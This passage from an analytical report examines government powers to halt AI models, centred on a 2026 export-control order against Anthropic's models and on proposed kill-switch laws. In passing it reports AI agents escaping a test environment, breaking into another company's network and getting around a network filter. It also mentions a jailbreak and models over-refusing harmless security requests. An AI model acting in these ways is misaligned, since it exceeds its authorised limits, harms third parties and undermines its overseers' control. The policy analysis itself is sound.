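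*Vullo* also does not cover every misuse of leverage. If an official threatened a recall order to make a company build a factory in a particular state, the demand would have nothing to do with safety or speech. The company would have to rely on other laws, such as those limiting the agency's powers, and it might give in before a judge could apply them.

### Signs that would tell them apart

A single agreement rarely shows why an agency accepted it. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish capture and coercion from sound negotiation.

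| Evidence | Capture | Coercion | Sound negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's written risk assessment | The remedy falls well short of it, with no explanation | The demands go well beyond the hazard | The remedy matches it, or the agency explains the gap |
| What changes the terms | Lobbying or a job offer | A political dispute with the company | New evidence or a better remedy |
| Treatment of similar companies | Well-connected companies get easier terms | Critics of the government get harsher terms | Similar hazards get similar terms |
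| What happens afterwards | Nobody checks whether the company kept its promises | The pressure continues after the company fixes the hazard | The agency checks the remedy and then drops the threat |
| Staff who object | Managers sideline those who want tougher action | Managers sideline those who call the demands excessive | Managers record and answer objections |

None of these signs is conclusive. A well-connected company may get easier terms because it has better engineers, and a critic of the government may really have a dangerous product. An official who offered to drop a safety demand in return for something unrelated would provide stronger evidence, because the offer would suggest either that the hazard was not serious enough to justify the demand or that the official was willing to leave people exposed to it.

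Changes of inspector could also provide evidence. If a new inspector assigned to an airline finds long-standing violations, the previous inspector may have been too lenient. Researchers could compare many such changes to see whether violations go unpunished more often the longer an inspector has dealt with the same airline.

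## What did the June 2026 halt of Anthropic's models show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. Officials had first pressed the company to withdraw the models voluntarily, without success. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after private talks.

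The department used export law, which nobody had applied to an AI model in this way before. It had no purpose-made AI halt power, meaning a legal power to order a developer to stop training a model or to suspend access to it. The episode is still the closest thing to a real test of one, because it included a request, an explicit threat, an order and a negotiated end.

### A voluntary system, then an order

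Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough cyber capabilities to qualify.

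Trump's order specified that nothing in its section on the framework authorised compulsory licensing of new models. But another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, so officials could still use export controls.

According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access. If it did so because of the threat, this was a shadow effect. But a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had acted without any threat of export controls, and neither side has published records that would show which account is correct.

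Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

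On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

### The hours before the letter

Much of what is known about 12 June comes from people who spoke anonymously and had a side to defend. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes three calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about half a dozen senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The table compares the two sides' accounts.

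| Question | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the company have? | Officials spent hours trying to persuade it to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes |
| Was Amodei available? | Staff said he was at a wellness retreat | The retreat story is false, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request |
| What was the evidence? | The National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" | The government gave no details at first, and later only verbal evidence |
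| How dangerous was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It was narrow, and other public models could do the same things |
| Did the company cooperate? | It dismissed the problem | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |

The two sides agree on the basic sequence. Officials wanted the models offline and told Anthropic that export controls would follow, and Anthropic argued instead of withdrawing the models. Even in the White House's account, Amodei asked for more time and information. In another copy of the Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior official says that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision" and describes the order as "a last resort".

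Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It covered only foreign nationals, but these included people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

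### Was the model dangerous?

Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models did. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model tested could do the same, including a small Anthropic model. If this is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop anyone using the technique, because they could have switched to another model.

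Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders supported it. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

The government has published no technical assessment that would let outsiders check its account. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When pressed, he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original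 and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Both statements could be true. Strong safeguards can have a serious gap, and CAISI may have reached its view only after 12 June. The government may also have classified evidence about who was trying to misuse the model. An independent laboratory could resolve part of the dispute by running Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and its rivals and comparing their outputs.

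### Why the threat failed

Anthropic did not withdraw the models even after officials explicitly threatened to order it. Its doubts about the evidence are one reason. The bargaining model suggests that it also had little to gain by complying voluntarily, because the threatened order would have had nearly the same result as the withdrawal officials requested. By contrast, a company that the FDA asks to recall food may expect an ordered recall to cost it much more than a voluntary one.

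A threat to order what the company has just been asked to do works only if the company thinks the agency is very likely to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the models would cost the company $100 million, an order would cost it $120 million and other pressure would cost it $10 million. The company should then agree only if it puts the chance of an order at 0.75 or higher. In the first recall example, where a $40 million recall could avert a $100 million order, a chance of 0.30 was enough.

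Anthropic had little time to become certain. It says it had 90 minutes and no details of the danger. The FDA, by contrast, gave Kasel two business days to decide about its pet treats and had laboratory results as evidence. Anthropic may also have thought that officials would hesitate to apply export law so broadly.

The order made delay hurt Anthropic instead of helping it, as the suspension of DCPA had done to AMVAC. Before the order, Anthropic could keep selling Fable 5 while it argued. Afterwards, it lost business every day. The timing was awkward because Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said the order could make investors less enthusiastic.

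### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department acted through an is-informed letter, a private letter telling one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models anywhere or transferring them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

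Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named the kind of risk this regulation covers but did not give the evidence for it, which explains why Anthropic could complain of receiving no specific reasons while Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported a reason.

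According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. An earlier rule had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. The department had also never treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters do not think the department already has that power.

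The worldwide scope was also new. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter also barred British and Canadian customers. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but doubted whether that worry could support a licence requirement for every foreigner.

In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (US House of Representatives, 2026). Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. A court would have to decide whether he is right, given that the department's letter also relies on the emerging-technology provision.

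Courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. Now that the department has lifted it, a judge could decide there is nothing left to rule on. The next developer would then have to guess whether a similar order would survive in court, as food companies still do with FDA recall orders.

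### The terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for the models and on their release. Fable 5 stayed offline.

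Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available again. According to DW, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that nobody has disclosed the specific terms.

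This arrangement works much like the NRC's confirmatory action letters. However, a nuclear plant's owner can look up the licence conditions the NRC may enforce, while no published rule defines what would count as a breach by Anthropic.

Anthropic's most direct response to the jailbreak was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Users of Fable 5 lost some convenience for a small gain in safety if Anthropic's own tests are right, but if the government was right about the danger, the order got a serious flaw fixed in under three weeks.

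Anthropic also published four commitments that go well beyond one jailbreak. It would give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government, and help develop a common industry standard. These may not all have been conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic says they combine new proposals with work it was already doing, and it had tested models with the government for nearly two years. Drafts exchanged between 12 and 30 June would show which commitments officials demanded and which the company volunteered.

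### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial exemption, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government had asked for this. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

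OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from users and said it should not become the long-term default. It evidently wanted a wider launch, so the request probably changed its plans. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have agreed if the government had been unable to stop the release. Bloomberg's Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, say that OpenAI acted "under pressure" and that the decision on Anthropic had reverberated at the company, but they do not quote anyone at OpenAI saying it feared an order.

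The bargaining model makes such a fear plausible. A few weeks of limited release costs far less than withdrawing a model that millions of people already use. Suppose the delay would cost OpenAI $20 million, an order would cost it $120 million as before, and other pressure would add $10 million to the cost of refusing. The company should then agree if it thinks the chance of an order is at least about one in 12. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it could easily have thought the chance was higher.

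But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It described the limited release as "the strongest path to broader availability" while it worked with the administration on the new framework, and helping to design that framework may get it rules it likes. It had also spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the models' safeguards and may have welcomed more time. Developers had staged releases before anyone used export controls this way. In April, Anthropic was giving an earlier version of Mythos only to selected organisations because of its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026).

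OpenAI's launch plans from before 12 June would be the best evidence of whether the order affected its release. If it had already planned a limited release of about the same length, the order made little difference. If it had planned an immediate public launch and dropped that plan as soon as the White House made its request, that would suggest a shadow effect, though the company might have agreed anyway to maintain good relations.

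### Threats to the rest of the industry

Some officials have said openly that the power should influence other companies. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models from companies that did not follow the executive order's route. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, has also said that the government can use export controls on companies that do not cooperate.

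These statements document a threat, but they do not show that anyone gave in to it. They make it more likely that companies will expect an order if they refuse, and the shadow effect depends on that expectation. The day after the shutdown, an unnamed person told Axios that the country now had a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House. An administration official made a narrower claim, that only models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government.

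In September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies would be policing themselves. The June order may have contributed, since every signatory had seen what happened to Anthropic, but the companies may have had other reasons to sign. In July OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network, as five senators recounted in a letter of 3 August (US Senate, 2026). That alone could have persuaded companies to promise better controls. They may also have hoped to head off stricter legislation, which is the motive in Segerson and Miceli's model.

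In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force issued a directive on rogue behaviour by AI systems. The July break-in is again an obvious cause, and the government might have issued the directive even if it had never halted Anthropic's models. Steps that companies take because the directive requires them also don't count as a shadow effect of the export power. To find such an effect, researchers would have to look for companies that went further than the directive required, or acted before it appeared, and ask why.

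The senators warned that American developers might be "overcorrecting" in response to an opaque government process. During the July break-in, the company under attack had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. If developers are overcorrecting, the threat of an order has made their models less useful to defenders. But Fable 5 already had unusually broad safeguards when Anthropic released it, so some of this caution came before the order. Comparing how often each developer's models refused the same harmless security requests before and after 12 June would help show how much caution the order added.

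Nobody outside the government can count the threats, because is-informed letters are private. The House members had to ask whether other AI developers had received one. The public learned about Anthropic's letter because the company announced it and journalists obtained copies. A developer that changed an unreleased model after a telephone call would leave even less evidence. The senators therefore asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company, "formally or informally", to modify a model or face export controls.

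### The dispute with the Pentagon

The June order came while Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government. The Pentagon had insisted during contract negotiations on the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council. The designation stopped the military from using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work.

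The sequence suggests that the Pentagon used a security power as leverage in a contract dispute. It had been willing to buy the models on its own terms, which is hard to reconcile with seeing the supplier as a danger. The Commerce Department also kept an agreement to test the same company's models. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier that limits how the military uses its product is itself a risk, since the limits might interfere with an operation. But a government with that worry can buy from someone else, and barring contractors from using the models as well adds a penalty.

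Kahn reported that some people saw the June order as more of the same punishment. Unnamed officials who spoke to Axios gave that view some support. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that resolving the problem might come down to an "attitude fix". Officials also resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Neither complaint concerns whether Fable 5 was safe. Michael had also publicly attacked Anthropic, which makes his remark about uncooperative companies harder to read as a comment on safety alone.

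Some evidence also counts against this reading. In April both Anthropic and the White House had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's other dealings with the government, and a White House official told Axios that the June order was completely unrelated to it. The order followed a specific report from Amazon, and officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before issuing it. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and is not reported to have required the company to make concessions on weapons or surveillance. It also asked OpenAI, which was not in the same dispute, to limit a release.

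A safety concern probably prompted the June order, and bad relations may have made officials quicker to issue it and Anthropic slower to trust them. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who has criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI's milder treatment does not settle the question of motive, because OpenAI agreed when asked. A better comparison would be a company on good terms with the White House that released an equally capable model and refused to withdraw it.

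The courts may reveal more about the Pentagon's motives than about the Commerce Department's, because Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label, and a lawsuit can force officials to explain themselves and produce documents. By contrast, the talks that brought back Fable 5 ended with a letter that the public knows mainly from journalists who have seen it. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) says that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, but the Atlantic Council described the litigation as still under way in July.

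## Would a statutory AI halt power work mainly as a threat?

In June the Commerce Department had to use export law against Anthropic because no American statute gave it an AI halt power. Politicians have since proposed two such powers, one federal and one Californian, and the European Union already has one. Experience with emergency powers over food, pesticides and reactors suggests that an AI halt power would work mainly as a threat when officials and a developer disagree about a model that is already on sale. It would be a weaker threat against work inside a laboratory, and could do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

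### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to cut off users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a developer to use those means, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and officials would have no direct control over the shutdown.

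The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, though the Secretary could change these definitions. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside structured testing. A model causes one if it:

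- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order must be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the D.C. Circuit, the court that heard GE's challenge to Superfund orders. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other breaches.

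The measures listed in the bill cover a model's use but not its training. The list is not exhaustive, so officials might still try to stop a training run, but the developer would have a good argument that Congress had not given them that power.

The bill had not become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

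### California's proposal

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published by California's Government Operations Agency on 18 November, recommends letting the state halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of humans losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A halt order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to block it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

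The developer would have the first chance to contain the problem, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Developers would also have to prepare plans with their cloud providers for shutting down both training and public access. The state could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

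Only the legislature can turn these recommendations into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown provision in 2024 and revived the idea in an order this September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

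### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask providers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind most chatbots, to meet their legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which in the Act means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. These measures are formally requests, but under Article 101 a provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

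Before any of this happens, the Act lets the Commission's AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, which would be much like a consent order.

The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could go straight to a request. The provider would still normally have at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter was too urgent. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such stage, so any bargaining before an American order would probably happen by phone, as it did in June.

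The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since 2 August 2026, which makes it the only one of these powers that a developer must already take into account.

### Can officials see the hazard?

At Davis-Besse, the NRC needed an inspection to get direct proof of a leak, and only FirstEnergy could shut the reactor down for one. AI developers have similar control over the evidence about unreleased models, because they run the tests and keep the logs. In the European Union, developers must report serious incidents, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the think tank LawAI, says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that legal uncertainty about the duty may be part of the reason.

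Once a model is public, outsiders can test it too, so officials are more likely to have the evidence for a credible threat after a release than before it. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak within two days of the release, and Anthropic could not have kept them from looking. By contrast, nobody outside FirstEnergy could examine a reactor lid this way.

Independent testers could narrow the gap, but only if they are willing to report bad news. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. This resembles the proposal to rotate airline inspectors.

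Some AI hazards may also be hard for the developer to see because a model, unlike corroded steel, can conceal them. A model that hides an ability from its monitoring system would meet the test in the AI Kill Switch Act, but officials could not prove it until someone noticed the hidden ability.

### Would a developer believe the threat?

Drug companies had seen no Secretary suspend a medicine in 15 years, and phenformin stayed on sale. AI developers, by contrast, have seen the Commerce Department issue its order within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so they would now be unwise to assume that officials will hesitate.

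A new statute could make an order easier to defend in court, which should make the threat more credible, but this depends on the hazard. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on the evidence reported in June. The worry was that people would misuse the model, and the bill allows an order over misuse only after it has caused deaths or heavy damage. Officials would have had to rely on export law again. California's trigger and Article 93 both allow action before anyone is hurt.

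For hazards that come from the model itself, the federal trigger may be too easy to meet. An AI agent that pursues any goal its operator did not intend could cause a covered incident, even if the consequences are trivial. Officials could then look for a small incident when they wanted leverage in a larger dispute. The requirement that orders be proportionate would limit what they could impose, but a company under direct pressure from a Secretary might not want to rely on that limit.

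The threatened fine would matter much more to some companies than to others. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. If the model earned $20 billion a year, the fine would be a little over a third of daily revenue. The fine alone might not persuade such a company to obey, but it might still do so because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

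Cutting off a model that hospitals or power companies use could do serious harm, and a developer that knows this may expect officials to back down. The bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring developers to be able to move such users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This requirement could strengthen the threat more than higher fines would, because officials could halt the model with less harm to those users.

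### What does stopping cost in a race?

AI companies compete to release the most capable model, so a company that stops may lose sales during the pause and may also lose customers to a rival and not catch up. Carmakers face a mild version of this pressure when they wait for a competitor to announce a recall first.

The race makes both voluntary and ordered pauses more costly for a developer. Suppose that refusing a request to pause would cost the developer $50 million through pressure other than the threat of an order. The table uses invented figures to show how likely an order must be before the developer agrees.

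| Situation | Cost of agreeing | Cost of an order | Chance of an order needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $200 million | $300 million | 0.50 |
| A rival gains ground during the pause | $800 million | $900 million | 0.83 |
| The same rival, but an ordered pause lasts twice as long | $800 million | $1.7 billion | 0.44 |
| The same rival, but officials ask the company to disable only one capability | $100 million | $900 million | 0.06 |

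The second row resembles Anthropic's position in June, and the last row is closer to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. A race therefore makes it hard to threaten a company into halting completely, but it can make smaller concessions easier to get, because the company has so much to lose from an order.

An order that stopped every developer at once would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but the AI Kill Switch Act allows orders only against the company responsible for an incident. California's proposed cap on self-improving AI might apply to all developers in the state, but competitors elsewhere could carry on. Under either measure, a developer could argue, sincerely or not, that a pause would only help a less careful rival.

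### Do a few large developers have a reason to cooperate?

Scholz's tit-for-tat model works best when a regulator and a company expect to deal with each other again. The federal bill's thresholds would limit it to a small group of developers, each of which will probably release several models and seek government contracts or approvals. These repeated dealings would give officials more leverage than the FDA had over Triangle. Sarepta may have paused its gene therapy partly because it depended on the FDA for its other products.

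However, the number of companies matters less if emergencies are rare. GE had received many cleanup orders and could learn from them how the EPA behaved. After two or three AI halts in several years, a developer would still know little about how officials would treat a different hazard, especially after a change of government.

A developer may also think that the next model will decide the race. Future goodwill from a regulator would then matter little compared with finishing first, so the developer would have less reason to cooperate just when its model is most capable. Nobody knows how many developers think this way, or whether they would act on it.

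A small industry also makes regulatory capture easier. Officials and company staff will get to know each other, move between the same jobs, and rely on the same few experts. Years of close dealings between Southwest Airlines and the FAA helped the company more than the agency.

### Can anyone check that a company has stopped?

When AMVAC paused its sales of DCPA, the EPA could not ensure that the pause would last. The public withdrawal of an AI model is easier to check because thousands of customers would notice if the model came back.

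It is much harder to check whether a company has stopped using a model internally or training its successor. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify compliance with an order through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other technical checks. They would need specialists who could tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same computers. Cloud providers could confirm how much computing power a developer was using, but some developers own their data centres.

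The bill requires these checks only after an order. A developer that paused voluntarily to avoid an order would not automatically face an inspection, so officials might be unable to verify that it kept its promise. Article 93 is stronger in principle because the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding and fine it for breaking them, but the Commission would still have to find out about the breach.

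In Chrysler's Jeep recall, dealers were slow to make the agreed repairs, but NHTSA could count them. If a laboratory promises to limit a risky kind of training, regulators may have nothing comparable to count unless they define a measure at the start.

### What if the weights are already public?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, and the developer cannot stop them. According to Al Bayan, California's report says that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

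Many recalled cars are never repaired, even though carmakers often know who owns them and dealers offer the repairs for free. Recalling published model weights would probably be harder, because a developer may not know who has copies, and the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to delete it. The EPA could ban growers from using their old stocks of DCPA, but growers are much easier to find than people who have copied a file.

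A halt power could therefore affect an open-weight model only before its release. A company that feared an order might keep the weights private or publish a less capable version. This shadow effect could be large, but officials would have to identify the hazard earlier than they did with Fable 5. The AI Kill Switch Act would help them little, because it requires an incident first and may not cover a developer that publishes weights without also running the model for customers.

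The same problem arises if someone steals the weights or a model copies itself to another computer. An order to the developer could stop further copies but would not affect those already outside the developer's control.

### The laboratories' own pauses

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the first pauses followed.

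On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

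OpenAI went further in September. An agent in a training run had got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

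These pauses show that a developer will sometimes make real sacrifices without an order or a dedicated halt statute. They are some evidence against the view that a race makes any pause impossible. But they do not show what developers would do without any threat. The Commerce Department had already halted Anthropic's models in June, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July. A developer that had just lost control of its agents could reasonably have feared being halted next.

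The companies also had good reasons of their own. A model that breaks into other companies' networks can bring lawsuits, drive away customers and damage the developer's own systems. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters, and OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen a suit of that kind in August. These risks count as other pressure in the bargaining model, and they may have been enough.

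Researchers could compare OpenAI's response to the RubyGems incident in May with its response to the break-in at Hugging Face, since the June order came between them. If the company did much less after the RubyGems incident, fear of an order might explain part of the change. But the break-in may have been more serious, so internal discussions of the two incidents would be better evidence. It would be especially useful to know whether executives discussed export controls when they chose the length of the August pause.

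The companies also set the terms of the pauses, deciding what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run. This may have been a reasonable decision based on better safeguards, but a regulator with a halt power could have asked for a longer pause or independent evidence. The power might therefore have changed the terms of the pauses even if the companies would have paused anyway.

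### When there is no time to bargain

The bargaining model may not apply to the worst AI emergencies. A dispute over cheese or a reactor can last for weeks, but AI agents can attack many computers within hours. If officials spent those hours persuading a reluctant developer, the harm might be done before the developer agreed. The halt power would then be valuable for its use rather than as a threat, like a mine inspector's powers when gas builds up underground.

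The July break-in at Hugging Face offers some support for this. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Nobody could have negotiated an end to the attack while it was happening, because nobody knew whom to contact.

But an order would have come too late for the same reason. In an emergency this fast, the duty to prepare may be the most valuable part of the American proposals. A developer that has already built and tested a way to shut its agents down can use it as soon as an alarm goes off, without waiting for officials. California's report proposes that independent testers regularly check that the shutdown works and that a model cannot resist it.

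Fear of a halt order could encourage such preparation, but so could a simple rule with inspections and fines. If most of the benefit comes from the rule, people might credit an unused halt power with safety that it did not produce.

Orders could also become routine if officials kept them narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary order a company to suspend a single account or pattern of use, which is more like putting one truck out of service than taking a medicine off the market. Officials might use such orders often, and companies would learn from them what evidence officials needed. A complete shutdown would probably remain rare, and would work mainly as a threat whenever the danger developed slowly enough for officials and the company to talk first.

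### Critics of a halt power

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could immediately use such a law against a cyber intrusion. He thinks they are far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. The July timeline supports his doubt about speed. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic during their contract dispute gives some support to his concern about misuse.

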